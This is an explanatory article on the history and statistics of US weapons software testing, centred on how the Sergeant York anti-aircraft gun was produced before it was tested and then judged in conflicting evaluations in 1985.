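# Past failures of weapons software testing and their lessons for AI

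## How weapons software is tested and what counts as failure

Modern weapons depend on software to identify targets, steer missiles, run pilots' displays and keep maintenance records. Armed forces test that software before they rely on it, and in the United States much of the testing follows rules that Congress wrote. Since the late 1970s, several American weapons have failed tests after production began, and others have passed their tests and then failed in use, sometimes killing American or allied troops. The public record of these cases is unusually full because the Pentagon must send many of its test findings to Congress, and congressional auditors examine its programs. The record is also relevant to newer weapons that use machine learning, in which behavior comes from training on data rather than from rules that programmers wrote, because these weapons go through largely the same system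 of tests.

### From written requirement to full production

A weapon program starts with a statement of what the military needs. The program office, the team of officers and civilians that manages the purchase, turns the need into specifications: written, measurable requirements in the contract, such as a detection range or a number of hours of operation between failures. The procedure for setting requirements changes from time to time. According to DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which the Pentagon's acquisition university maintains, a new process replaced the old one in January 2026. The order of the later steps has been steadier, and GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) lays it out. (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office, audits programs for Congress.)

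The contractor and the program office first run developmental tests under controlled conditions to learn whether the weapon meets its specifications. Under the Department of Defense's *Operational and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Software* (2024), the software developer starts with "unit tests" on individual sections of code, and later tests check whether the sections work together. On the largest programs, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, a Pentagon official outside the program, approves the developmental test plan.

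If the results look good enough, the contractor starts low-rate production, a limited run that gets the factory working and supplies weapons for operational tests. In operational tests, ordinary military users try to carry out the mission under realistic conditions. Each military service has an operational test agency that plans and runs these tests. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) requires trained operators, a weapon that represents the production model, and the weather, threats and supporting systems expected in war.

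A separate Pentagon official, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), approves the test plan and judges the results. The director's organization, the operational test office, must determine whether a weapon is "effective" and "suitable." A weapon is effective if representative users can accomplish the mission with it in the expected environment. It is suitable if a unit can keep it in service, which depends on factors such as reliability, maintenance and safety. An anti-aircraft gun that consistently hits its targets but is under repair half the time may be effective but unsuitable.

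Full-rate production follows, if the senior official responsible for the program approves it. More operational tests may come afterwards to check repairs and upgrades.

In practice, these stages are less separate than the sequence implies. Planners already try to collect data for operational tests during developmental ones, since a redesign costs less early on. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the operational test office, DOT&E, proposed to greatly reduce, or even eliminate, the separation between contractor, developmental and operational tests to field weapons faster. Finding faults earlier would be a gain, but the separation also has a purpose, which goes back to the complaints that led Congress to create the office.

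### The law of 1983

Before 1983, the people who judged operational tests had a stake in the result. GAO later wrote that Congress acted after reports that conflicts of interest in the oversight of operational testing had led to inadequate tests and to new weapons that performed poorly. In June 1983, GAO witnesses had told the Senate about a shortage of aerial targets and of equipment to imitate enemy electronic warfare. Their testimony, *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation* (1983), also warned that the Pentagon was fielding major weapons with little or no knowledge of how they would perform. By then the Army was already buying the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun that had not yet undergone a realistic battlefield test.

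Senator William Roth gave his account of the motives the same day, in a statement that appears in Acquisition Talk's *Why weapon systems are inadequately tested* (2019), a post on a defense procurement blog. He said that the contractor wants to reach production quickly, and so do the officers and civilians in the Pentagon whose reputations depend on the program. Roth saw nothing wrong with haste as long as somebody independent checked what the weapon could do. His colleague Pryor (1995), in *Operational Test and Evaluation*, a Senate speech defending the law the two had helped write, compared testing without an independent check to students grading their own exams.

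In September 1983 Congress passed Public Law 98-94, and section 1211 created the operational test office. The president appoints its director from civilian life, with the Senate's consent. The director reports straight to the Secretary of Defense, is independent of the officials in charge of research and development, and may examine any test records in the department. The law also gave the director two points of control over a major program:

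- Operational testing cannot begin until the director has approved the test plan in writing, including its funding.
- The Pentagon cannot make a final decision to go beyond low-rate production until the director has reported on the tests and the responsible committees of Congress have received the report. It must cover whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Congress gets the same text as the Secretary.

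The statute forbids full production until the director reports on whether adequate tests have confirmed the weapon's worth. The Secretary may then buy the weapon even if the report is damning. GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) overstated the requirement when it summarized the law as requiring the director to report that adequate tests had confirmed the weapon's worth. GAO was clearer in 1997, when it said the office can lower the risk of inadequate testing but cannot ensure that only proven weapons reach full production.

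Later amendments closed some gaps. The rule, now in *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, requires a major weapon to complete its initial operational test before full production. An assessment based only on computer models, simulation or program documents does not count as that test. The contractor's employees may not help conduct it, except in jobs the military expects them to do for the weapon in combat.

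The office has had opponents from the start. According to the Washington Examiner's *They Only Say No*, which is hostile to the office, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger took more than a year to appoint the first director. A Pentagon advisory panel complained in 1993 of unnecessary oversight and excessive detail, and in 1995 the House tried to abolish the office.

In a 1997 review of 13 weapons programs, GAO concluded that the office's involvement had made testing more realistic and more thorough. The Air Force, for example, saw no need to test a mass parachute drop from its C-17 transport before deciding on full production, but the office insisted. The tests showed that turbulence behind aircraft in close formation could make parachutes swing or collapse, risking serious injury or death. However, GAO had deliberately picked programs that the office was known to have influenced, and it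 did not work out whether the extra tests were worth their cost.

### Concurrency, regressions and deficiency categories

Concurrency means producing a weapon while it is still being developed and tested. Managers accept it to save time, but a fault discovered late already exists in finished weapons, which then need repair or replacement. The 1983 law limits concurrency but still allows low-rate production to start before any operational test. In 1986, GAO warned that this could let the Army start production in an accelerated program without knowing whether the weapon could do its basic job.

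Software may avoid some of the cost of concurrency, because a new version can be installed in every finished weapon without replacing any parts. But a new version can also cause a regression, in which a function that worked in an earlier version fails. Functions share code, data and computer time, so repairing one may disturb another. The usual defense is to repeat old tests on each new version. The Department of Defense assigns this "regression testing" to the software developer, with support from operational testers. Its effectiveness depends on how many old tests the developer repeats and whether any of them exercise the function that broke.

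Testers record the faults they find as deficiencies and sort them by severity. Category I is the most severe class, but its exact meaning varies. Defense News' *FAQ*, a guide to the ratings of the F-35 fighter, compares three versions:

| Who applies it | What makes a deficiency Category I |
|---|---|
| F-35 program | It could cause death, severe injury or loss of the aircraft, critically restricts combat readiness, prevents a primary or secondary mission, stops the production line, or blocks a critical test. An acceptable workaround does not remove it from the category. |
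| Air Force | Broadly similar dangers and mission limits, but an acceptable workaround can lower the rating. Serious technical, cost or schedule risk to the project can also qualify. |
| Navy and Marine Corps | A high probability of lost control, damage or injury during a mission, a severe hazard, inadequate performance, or a need for excessive effort by the operator. |

A count of Category I deficiencies is therefore a poor way to compare programs, and it doesn't show which problems matter most to pilots. Some of the F-35's most serious deficiencies had occurred only a handful of times, at the limits of what the aircraft could do. The Air Force's first priority was a group of lower-rated software problems that made it harder for pilots to follow the battle. An Air Force officer told Defense News that each problem was small, but that fixing them together would help a great deal.

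### Two meanings of software failure

Mechanical parts such as bearings wear out at different times. Engineers can estimate how often they fail by running many of them, and mechanics can replace a worn one. Software does not wear out. Its faults are mistakes in the design or code, so every weapon running the same version has the same faults from the day of installation, as does any spare computer running that version. A fault may stay hidden for years because it has an effect only when certain inputs trigger it, such as a particular speed or two targets crossing at the wrong moment. Running the software for thousands of hours without those inputs will not reveal the fault.

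Hardware can have design faults of this kind as well. When the Army tested its Javelin antitank missile, the operational test office required soldiers to carry the missiles a realistic distance before firing them. Some then failed to leave the launch tube, and the Army traced the problem to the design of a wiring harness, according to GAO. Firing more missiles straight from the crate might never have exposed it. Unlike hardware, software doesn't wear out, so all its faults are design faults, and usually far more conditions might trigger them.

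*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents, compares an ordinary refrigerator with one that has software and a network connection. The ordinary one breaks in a limited number of physical ways, such as a puncture that lets gas escape. The connected one can also fail because its owner installed new wi-fi and forgot to reconnect it. In that case it is not obvious that the software failed, because every line may have done what its designers intended.

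Under the usual, narrow definition, software fails when the code departs from its specification. This definition is practical because a tester can measure the departure and a buyer can hold the contractor to it. Under a broader definition, software also fails when the code meets its specification but the mission still goes wrong. Ding gives the example of drones that crashed because the buttons for different settings looked too much alike. An investigator who uses the narrow definition may clear the software and blame the crew.

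The two meanings correspond roughly to the two kinds of test. Developmental tests check whether the software meets its specification. If the specification is wrong or incomplete, a weapon can pass all of them, and the first real chance to notice the problem may be an operational test years later. Ding argues that this is too late. He cites research on military aviation mishaps that places 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions in the concept stage, before most users have seen anything. He recommends that contractors build software in short cycles with users involved throughout. He supports this remedy with only four case studies, but it is hard to dispute that users often give their verdict when the design is expensive to change.

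### How little a few successes prove

Even a well-designed operational test has few trials, because missiles, targets and test ranges are expensive. A weapon that goes through *n* trials without a failure may still have a failure rate well above zero, as a short calculation shows.

Let *p* be the true chance of failure in any one trial. The chance of a success is then 1 − *p*, and the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Now look for the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

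(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. Any higher rate would produce a clean run less than one time in twenty. For large *n*, the bound is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Trials, all successful | Upper bound on the failure rate | Approximation 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
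| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

A weapon that succeeds in ten trials out of ten could still plausibly fail as often as about one time in four. The true failure rate may be far lower, but ten trials are too few to show this. Lowering the upper bound to 1 percent takes about 300 trials without a failure.

Real programs often run only as many tests as the top row of the table, or fewer. For one version of the Navy's Standard Missile-2, a ship-launched missile meant to intercept ballistic missiles, the Navy planned two flights at sea, and the operational test office successfully pressed for five, GAO reported. Two flights without a failure would have left an upper bound of 78 percent on the failure rate. Five would lower it to 45 percent, which is still far from showing that the missile is reliable. The office's stronger argument was that the Navy's two flights would have used targets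 unlike the real threat, while some of the added flights would use realistic ones.

The formula holds only if the trials are independent and have the same chance of failure. Software can violate both conditions. Ten runs with identical inputs may amount to one trial, since the same code will often do the same thing each time. A new version could have a different chance of failure, so strictly speaking, testers must start counting trials again unless engineers can show that the changes do not matter. The Department of Defense therefore requires testers to review data they had already accepted if later hardware or software changes may have affected it.

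The trials must also resemble real use. If a radar tracks a single aircraft in clear weather 300 times without error, the 1 percent bound applies only to those conditions, not to twelve aircraft in rain with the enemy jamming. Live tests cannot cover every combat scenario, as DOT&E acknowledges, so testers also use simulation. In an afternoon, a simulator might run the 3,000 error-free trials needed for a bound of 0.1 percent. Those trials support the bound in real use only if the simulated weather, targets and jamming behave like the real ones, and checking that requires live tests.

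## Production before testing: the Sergeant York gun, 1977–1984

The Army wanted the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun on a tank chassis, to travel with armored divisions and protect them from attack jets and helicopters. By the end of 1983 it had ordered 146 of the guns, but it did not give them a realistic battlefield test until 1985. The Army had chosen to test late because it hoped to have the gun in service within about six and a half years, roughly half the usual time.

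### What the gun had to do

In the late 1960s, armies began to put antitank missiles on helicopters, and crews adopted a tactic called the pop-up. *An Ineffective System*, Phillips's short history of the Sergeant York, describes how a helicopter would hover behind cover, climb just high enough to fire, and drop out of sight again. By 1977 the Soviet Union had a helicopter missile with a range of 5 kilometers, while the U.S. Army's existing antiaircraft gun, the Vulcan, could reach only 1.2 kilometers.

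The Sergeant York, also called DIVAD (for "division air defense"), had a crew of three, two 40-millimeter cannons and two radars. A search radar scanned for aircraft, and a tracking radar followed one target closely enough for a computer to aim the guns. According to Defense Media Network's *DIVAD Wasn't a 'Cure All,' After All*, the Army expected the system to track up to 48 objects at once, identify the hostile ones, and fire at the closest first.

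The system had to find a helicopter, turn the turret by as much as 180 degrees, calculate the aim and fire within eight seconds, according to a case study by Major Michael Ditton, an Army lawyer (Department of the Army, 1988). At the maximum range of 4 kilometers, the shells needed another seven seconds to arrive.

Those seven seconds made jets hard to hit. A jet attacking at 450 knots covers about 1.6 kilometers in that time, so the computer has to aim where it expects the jet to be. The simplest prediction is that the jet will hold its course and speed. If the pilot starts a one-g turn just as the gun fires, the jet ends up about 240 meters from the predicted point (½ × 9.8 × 7²). General James Maloney, who ran the program, accepted this limit. "Of course DIVAD will miss if the target jinks," he told the journalist Gregg Easterbrook (*Why DIVAD Wouldn't Die*, Washington Monthly, 1984).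 Easterbrook, a persistent critic of the gun, thought a human gunner would do better because he can see a jet's nose and flaps move as it begins to turn. That may help at short range, but a human gunner's shells also take seven seconds to fly 4 kilometers.

Hovering helicopters raised a different problem. The radar came from the F-16 fighter and used the Doppler effect to separate moving objects from the ground. An echo from an approaching object comes back at a higher frequency than the radar sent out:

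frequency shift = 2 × speed toward the radar ÷ wavelength

If a radar has a wavelength of 3 centimeters, which is typical of fighter radars, a jet approaching at 230 meters per second shifts the echo by about 15,000 hertz. Hills and trees can return much stronger echoes than an aircraft, but with hardly any shift, so the radar can discard everything with a shift near zero. However, the body of a hovering helicopter also has a shift near zero. Its rotor blades move, but their echo is weaker and flickers. Engineers can loosen the filter to detect the helicopter, but it may then also let in echoes from branches swaying in the wind.

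The Department of the Army case study also reports that the radar detected moving targets well but had difficulty with stationary ones. The Federation of American Scientists' page *M247 Sergeant York DIVAD* adds that the radar could not distinguish a hovering helicopter from a clump of trees, and that echoes from the gun's own barrels confused the fire control. Both claims are plausible, but the page cites no source for them and gives the wrong date for the program's cancellation.

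Easterbrook noticed that the gun's radar and computer were badly matched. The radar could follow a maneuvering jet but could not find a hovering helicopter, while the computer could aim at the helicopter but not at the jet.

### The accelerated strategy

The program began in February 1977. In January 1978 the Army gave fixed-price contracts to Ford Aerospace and General Dynamics, which had 29 months to build competing prototypes. The Army would test both, pick one, and let the winner finish the design while producing guns. GAO's 1986 review describes the competition's rules, most of which saved time or money by leaving something about the gun to be found out later.

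Army officials met each company for only two days every three months and otherwise relied on the company's own reports. The Army also restricted access to the companies and their data, to protect trade secrets and make the losing company less likely to protest. As a result, few people outside the project office knew how the designs were progressing. The project manager had warned in May 1978 that there might be too little information to justify the budget, and the lack of data did contribute to the loss of the first year's production money, which delayed the production decision by 18 months.

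Both companies had to use components that already worked in other weapons. Ford combined the chassis of the M48A5 tank, Swedish Bofors cannons and the F-16 radar. The Army expected the main difficulty to be getting the parts to work together, but it underestimated how hard that would be. Using proven parts also made officials more willing to accept a short test program, although nobody had tested them together. Even the chassis was a doubtful choice, because its engine had half the power of the new M1 tank's and the gun's turret weighed ten tons more than the tank turret it replaced.

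The Army set 12 firm requirements and ranked another 43 by priority, and a company could give up any of the 43 to lower its price. Ford gave up night vision, although the Army wanted a gun that could fight by day and night. It was much easier to calculate the saving than to judge the effect on a crew fighting in the dark, and the Army did not plan to run full tests with its own soldiers until after production had begun.

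It also put off many tests, including those of cold-weather operation, durability, transport, and whether electromagnetic interference would disrupt the electronics. The Army delayed planning for repair manuals, test equipment and training until it had picked a winner, so that it would not pay for two sets. This made financial sense, but without manuals and training, ordinary soldiers could not operate and repair the prototypes, as an operational test requires.

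The purchase dates discouraged waiting more than anything else. Ford's contract of May 1981 gave the Army options to buy 50 guns in May 1982, 96 a year later, and 130 (later reduced to 117) the year after that. The companies had set the prices while they were still competing. Each option depended on a date, and none required the gun to pass a test first.

If the gun was not ready when the favorable price was due to expire, the Army could buy it anyway or wait and perhaps have to bargain with its only manufacturer. Officials could see the cost of waiting immediately, while the consequences of buying too early were uncertain and might fall on their successors several years later. GAO found that officials gave the favorable prices too much weight, even when the gun had serious technical problems.

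A warranty made early purchases look safer. Ford had to correct design defects without raising the price, which was more than most weapons contracts of the time required. However, the warranty covered only whether the gun met its specifications in a developmental test. If the gun met them but failed to protect anyone in an operational test, the warranty did not require Ford to fix it.

### From the shoot-off to the limited test

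The Army got its first chance to test the prototypes in June 1980, at Fort Bliss, Texas. They were less finished than the Army had expected. It cancelled a planned 30-day demonstration, and the competition ended two months late.

By most accounts General Dynamics scored 19 hits and Ford nine. Washington Monthly adds that the targets flew in straight lines and that Ford's gun hit only helicopters. Ford won anyway, which the Department of the Army case study, citing Easterbrook, attributes to the scoring. Both companies fired some shells with proximity fuzes, which set off the shell near a target. An Army laboratory reportedly counted Ford's explosions as kills and disqualified General Dynamics's because its fuze was not a regulation type.

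GAO objected to the timing of the Army's decision, though it did not dispute the choice of Ford. Both prototypes still needed so much work that the Army might have learned more by developing them further before choosing. GAO had recommended this in January 1980, but the Pentagon had answered that both guns would probably prove about equally durable and that it needed the money and time elsewhere.

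Ford then began correcting the faults. A "check test" from November 1981 to January 1982 was supposed to confirm the repairs, but it did not show that Ford had fixed everything, and the ammunition feed performed poorly. In February 1982, GAO's *Tests and Evaluations Still in Progress Should Indicate Division Air Defense Gun's Potential Effectiveness* warned that mobility results were missing and that the Army would not fully evaluate maintenance and supply until almost two years after the production decision. GAO called production without the mobility results a risk, but said success in later tests might excuse the shortcomings.

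The first option came due in May 1982, and the Army bought the 50 guns. Officials said the gun met most performance requirements and had made enough progress. The Pentagon's inspector general later found that the review board lacked operational test data it was supposed to have before deciding. Complete data became available in November, six months after the purchase. The Department of the Army case study concludes that the need to use the option in May overrode the case for waiting.

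Meanwhile, the Army was trying to start a seven-month test of reliability and durability. After three attempts to show that the prototype was ready, the Army's test agencies judged it unsuitable for testing and gave up. The last attempt included a 50-mile drive. The radar fire control was unreliable, a display failed intermittently, and the ammunition feed still did not work properly. In a cold chamber, the main computer behaved erratically below 25 degrees Fahrenheit and the hydraulics leaked. GAO's dates for these attempts conflict. Its schedule shows them ending in April 1982, just before the production decision, but according to its text, the Army postponed the start until May.

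Pentagon officials explained that constant testing had nearly worn out parts of the prototype, which also lacked features of the production model. But GAO found that newer prototypes and the first production guns also had reliability problems. In one durability and reliability test, the Army planned to drive the gun 4,000 miles and fire 15,000 rounds. Connor (1984), a GAO official, told the Senate that the gun covered less than 300 miles because its subsystems kept failing, and that testers had time to fire only about 3,600 rounds.

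Ford and the project manager then ran a smaller reliability program themselves. GAO's *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* (1983) noted that agencies independent of the project manager normally do the testing. GAO recommended that the Under Secretary of the Army see the project manager's assessment before the second option came due. It also advised the Pentagon not to use the strategy for other weapons until someone could evaluate its benefits. The Army used the second option in 1983 and bought 96 more guns.

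The first production gun arrived in March 1984, five months late. By that September, according to Connor, Ford reported that the gun met 18 of the 26 specifications in a new round of tests. The unresolved specifications included classifying targets with the search radar, reaction time, and the chance of hitting an aircraft that was not maneuvering. These were among the gun's most important capabilities, and more than two years had passed since the decision to produce it. Even so, Army analysts told GAO they were generally pleased and that the gun did at least as well as the prototypes.

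Early in 1984, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering told the Army not to use the third option until it had solid test results. Ford should have delivered 33 production guns by then, and several tests that should have come first were late or had not started. He also complained that the tests since the production decision had been short and unrealistic, and had used guns that differed from one another. He ordered a realistic operational test.

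The Army held what it called a limited test of three guns over five days that July, with Ford doing repairs and processing data. Some in the Army were reluctant to call the test operational because it lacked fully trained troops, established tactics and spare parts. The guns hit moving targets and tracked several at once, even with some jamming. But they were unreliable, had trouble with jamming at longer distances, and struggled to keep up with M60 tanks, which were older and slower than the M1. They took 10 to 11 seconds to react to hovering helicopters and 11 to 19 seconds for airplanes, when the requirement was eight.

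Senior Army officials later dismissed the eight-second requirement as unrepresentative of the modern battlefield, which would mean the Army had spent years judging the gun against the wrong standard.

The target for the hovering test caused the most argument. The Army had no suitable helicopter drone that could hover, so it fixed one at a set height and turned its rotors with electric motors. Washington Monthly reported that the gun could not find the drone until testers fitted it with four lenses that strengthen a radar echo. Army officers said the lenses made up for the drone being smaller than a Soviet attack helicopter. An unnamed Pentagon radar expert said they strengthened the echo many times more than the size difference required. The size difference is a legitimate reason to adjust the target, but without measurements of the drone's echo and a Soviet helicopter's, a hit proves little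 about whether the gun could find a Soviet helicopter.

GAO judged the limited test inconclusive because it was unrealistic and had too few trials. In September 1984, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger deferred further production until the Army had done more operational tests. After those tests, he cancelled the gun in 1985. The Pentagon had by then spent $1.8 billion on it, according to Time's *Son of the Sergeant York*.

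### The reviewing stand and the latrine fan

The Sergeant York is best known for two stories. In the first, the crew switched on the computer at a February 1982 demonstration for American and British officers, and the guns swung toward the reviewing stand. After technicians worked on the system, it fired into the ground 300 yards ahead. Ford's program manager blamed water from washing the vehicle the day before. The Department of the Army case study takes this story from Easterbrook's October 1982 article in the *Atlantic*. He later wrote that most of the facts in his first article came from off-the-record sources and that they were all vigorously denied. The date, the place and Ford's explanation make the story more credible, but it rests on one hostile reporter.

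Later versions are less reliable. Defense Media Network moves the incident to after the 1984 tests and says that congressmen were in the audience and that several people were hurt as they ran for cover. It cites no source for any of these details.

There is better support for the story that a Sergeant York locked on to a latrine's ventilation fan during a test in late 1982. *Washington Monthly* credits the report to Michael Duffy of the trade paper *Defense Week*, and adds that Ford officials phoned him to ask that he call it a "building fan" or an "exhaust fan." If the call took place, Ford was disputing only the wording. The incident is also technically plausible, because a fan's turning blades return a shifted echo much as a helicopter's rotor does. The radar could have detected real movement that the computer then misclassified. Neither story appears in GAO's 1986 account of the tests,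 and the case against the gun does not depend on either.

### Why a similar strategy worked for a rocket launcher

The Sergeant York was late as well as unready, as GAO's comparison of the dates shows:

| Step | Original plan | Actual date, or Army projection before cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Competition between prototypes ends | September 1980 | November 1980 |
| Production decision | October 1980 | May 1982 |
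| First production gun arrives | June 1982 | March 1984 |
| Developmental test of production guns ends | January 1983 | May 1985 |
| Contract for the remaining guns | October 1982 | January 1986 (projected) |
| First unit ready for service | October 1983 | March 1987 (projected) |

The Army originally planned to order the remaining guns three months before the developmental test of the production model ended, and before any operational test of it. The delays had one benefit. By 1984, as Connor pointed out, the Army had more test information and less concurrency than it had planned for.

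The Sergeant York's projected time to fielding had grown from 6.5 years to about 10, still less than the average of nearly 12 for seven conventional Army programs. But the Sergeant York had skipped most of an early development stage. Counting from the start of engineering development, it needed 9.3 years, compared with an average of 7.7 for the other seven. The Army seems to have ended up doing much of the skipped work later, when it was already paying for production.

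The best evidence for the strategy is the Multiple Launch Rocket System, an armored vehicle that fires salvos of rockets at ground targets. The Army again held a competition of about the same length, ended it with a combined developmental and operational test, and gave the winner a contract to finish the design while starting production. The launcher entered service in March 1983, just over six years after the program began and only four months late.

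GAO offered several reasons for the difference, after what it called a limited review:

- The launcher was much simpler. It worked like artillery, so it did not have to find individual targets or hit moving ones. It needed no radar, its fire control was less sophisticated, and it did not have to fight at the front beside tanks.
- The Army set aside time for an operational test of production launchers before deciding on full production.
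- The Army did not stop to solve every problem. The launcher still had faults in reliability and accuracy when full production began, but its reliability was only 1 percent below the minimum, and the second operational test may have reassured officials.

The last reason complicates the comparison, since a program can look fast partly because the Army accepts its faults. Two programs are also too few to separate the effect of the strategy from the difficulty of the weapon. GAO found that the Sergeant York's tight schedule and limited testing left few chances to solve its technical problems before the Army committed itself to production, but it did not blame the strategy for the problems themselves, which can arise in any complex weapon. Still, the simplicity of the launcher is probably the most important difference. Proven parts are a much better guarantee that a new weapon will work when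 they have to do little more than they did in the old one.

In 1986 the Defense Department accepted most of GAO's findings but stood by its reasons. It replied that it had deliberately chosen an unusual strategy, aware of the risks and with the knowledge of Congress. When it approved production in 1982, it had argued that Ford knew how to fix the faults, that the Army urgently needed a new gun, and that delay would cost money. The last argument had some merit, since costs stayed fairly stable up to the cancellation, a result GAO called commendable. However, the Army never had to negotiate a price for the remaining guns without the fixed-price options.

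The department conceded that it had learned lessons about light supervision, but it saw no need for new guidance. Its rules already required managers to assess technical risk and allowed them to delay a program. GAO replied that the department needed to enforce those rules, since they had already applied when the Army planned the Sergeant York. GAO also wanted any future accelerated program to test for major operational shortcomings before even initial production. It later closed that recommendation as "not implemented" because the program it concerned had ended.

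## One set of test results, opposite verdicts: the Sergeant York in 1985

After Weinberger put off the third purchase, the Army tested production guns twice in the first half of 1985. In a developmental test, the gun met 141 of the 163 contract specifications that testers checked. In an operational test, crews used it to defend tanks in mock battles against jets and helicopters. The operational test office concluded that the gun was ineffective, but the Army concluded from the same battles that it protected troops significantly better than the older Vulcan.

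### The 22 missed specifications

The developmental test ran from December 1984 to May 1985 at three sites. The Sergeant York met 141 of 163 specifications, or 87 percent, but that score gives every specification the same weight. GAO reported that the Army's analysts considered seven of the 22 misses particularly significant. Some concerned the gun's ability to detect targets and to survive certain countermeasures. Another was that no sound warned the driver when the turret turned, which endangered him if his head was out of the hatch.

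Reliability was also poor. The subsystem that supplied power and moved the turret had to average 260 hours between failures but averaged only 36. The whole gun had to average 37 hours and averaged 21.

These two results are connected, because the failure rates of the parts add up to the failure rate of the gun. The power subsystem alone was failing slightly more often than the specification allowed for the entire gun. If it had met its own specification and everything else had stayed the same, the gun's failure rate would have been

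1/21 − 1/36 + 1/260 ≈ 0.024 per hour,

or one failure about every 42 hours, which would have passed. This assumes that every failure of the power subsystem also counted as a failure of the gun. A supporter of the program could fairly argue from these figures that Ford had one bad subsystem to fix. But a more reliable gun would not necessarily have been better at protecting tanks.

### Mock battles in California

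The operational test ran from April to June 1985. According to Time, Weinberger had ordered $54 million in tests under battlefield conditions. *Human Factors Performance Data for Future Forward Area Air Defense Systems (FAADS)* (Babbitt, Seven and Muckler, 1989), a study for the Army Research Institute, describes the mock battles. At Fort Hunter Liggett, a battalion with 21 to 26 M1 tanks attacked, fought a delaying action or drove in column. American jets and two to four Apache helicopters played the Soviet aircraft, and nobody fired live ammunition. Stinger missile teams and two Chaparral missile launchers also defended the battalion, so its losses did not depend on the gun alone.

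GAO counts 51 valid 30-minute trials. Babbitt and colleagues count 52, of which 29 were with the Sergeant York, 12 with the Vulcan, and 11 with the Vulcan and Chaparral together.

The Army's Training and Doctrine Command had decided that the Sergeant York would count as effective if air attacks destroyed 27 to 36 percent less of the friendly force than when the Vulcan defended it. For example, if a battalion lost 20 vehicles with the Vulcan, a 27 percent reduction would allow it to lose at most 14 with the Sergeant York, and a 36 percent reduction at most 12. Because the standard was relative, a battalion could meet it and still lose too many vehicles to go on fighting.

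The test had other weaknesses. The Army had planned 72-hour trials, but the recording equipment limited them to about half an hour. A gun that fails every 21 hours on average would fail three or four times in 72 hours but has only about a 2 percent chance of failing in half an hour. The short trials therefore hid much of the effect of breakdowns on a long battle. Testers changed the plan daily, and crews came to know the terrain because the scenarios repeated. The contractor also kept modifying hardware and software during the test, so later trials used a slightly different gun from earlier ones.

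Recorders on the guns showed that crews were slow to fire. In 271 engagements from 15 of the trials, crews took an average of 16.5 seconds to fire their first shot after a target appeared. This study gives the requirement as seven seconds. Crews typically spent almost eight seconds choosing a target. The sample covers only engagements in which the crew fired, so it leaves out every aircraft that escaped before the crew fired.

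The gun had a faster, automatic mode, in which the computer pointed the turret at the most threatening target and the crew only had to pull the trigger. It averaged 6.7 seconds, but crews used it in just three of the 271 engagements. They usually preferred to control the turret themselves because in automatic mode it could swing suddenly and dangerously. Although a developmental test could show that the automatic mode worked, finding out that crews would avoid it required testing with ordinary crews.

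### Four evaluations of the same trials

Four organizations evaluated the battles, and the first three belonged to the Army. The table follows GAO's account.

| Evaluator | Unit of analysis | Exclusions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat Developments Experimentation Center | Trials and single opportunities to engage an aircraft, with more weight on the opportunities | None reported | Ineffective |
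| Army's Operational Test and Evaluation Agency | Trials | Trials in which it judged that the aircraft posed no threat to friendly forces | Met the mission criteria, but not the requirements for availability and repair |
| Office of the Secretary of the Army | Trials | None reported beyond the agency's | Significantly better than the Vulcan, with some shortcomings to correct |
| Operational test office | Same data as the Army; unit not reported | None reported | Better than the Vulcan, but ineffective and unsuitable |

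The experimentation center doubted that trials were the right unit of analysis, because there were few of them and conditions varied widely both between and within trials. Its evaluators preferred to count each gun's opportunities to engage an aircraft, of which the Sergeant York had more than 1,200.

The figure of 1,200 opportunities overstates the evidence, because opportunities in the same trial share the same crews, terrain and weather. A standard correction divides the number of observations by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number in each trial and *r* is the correlation between them. With 1,200 opportunities in 29 trials, *m* is about 41. If *r* were 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, they would be worth about 240 independent opportunities. That is still far more than 29, but the center got the larger sample by measuring whether the gun dealt with each aircraft instead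 of whether the tanks survived each trial.

The operational test agency went back to the trials and the official pass mark, and removed the trials without a real threat. There is a good argument for doing so, since neither gun can save a tank that nobody is attacking. However, it left an even smaller sample than the one the center had considered too small. With so few trials, removing even one can decide the result, as an invented example shows. Suppose that each gun defends a force in four trials, with these losses:

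| | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Average of all trials | Average after exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old gun | 12 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 8.5 | 11 |
| New gun | 8 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Reduction in losses | | | | | 18% | 36% |

In the old gun's fourth trial, the attacking aircraft got lost and hardly threatened anyone. The new gun cuts losses by 18 percent and fails if that trial is counted, but cuts them by 36 percent if it is dropped, which passes even at the top of the 27 to 36 percent range for the pass mark. The evaluator can therefore reverse the verdict by applying a sensible rule to both guns, without changing any data. The usual protection is to write the rule down before the test and publish the result with and without the excluded trials. GAO does not say how many trials the agency removed, or with which gun, so the effect on the real verdict is unknown.

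The agency acknowledged that the pass mark had limitations, but the Army secretariat did not do so in its August 22 evaluation, which became the Army's official position.

In its 1986 reply to GAO, the Defense Department denied that the Army's evaluation had gone through three distinct levels. It described the center's report as a quick look, written before a detailed analysis of every trial was available, and said the final assessment drew on additional and more valid results. It also said the Army had never called the results favorable. The Army had found the gun significantly better than the Vulcan, but ineffective against helicopters hovering beyond the range Ford had designed it for.

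Better data is a fair reason to give the center's report less weight, but it does not explain why the secretariat left out the agency's reservations about the pass mark. It also did not have to lead to a more favorable verdict, since the operational test office reviewed the same data as the Army and agreed with the center that the gun was ineffective.

The office and the secretariat disagreed mostly about the standard the gun should meet. Both accepted that the Sergeant York was better than the Vulcan. The office asked whether the gun protected the force adequately, and found that it shot down too few helicopters while the tanks it was defending took heavy losses. Its director, Jack Krings, told reporters that the gun "was not operationally effective in adequately protecting friendly forces," Time reported.

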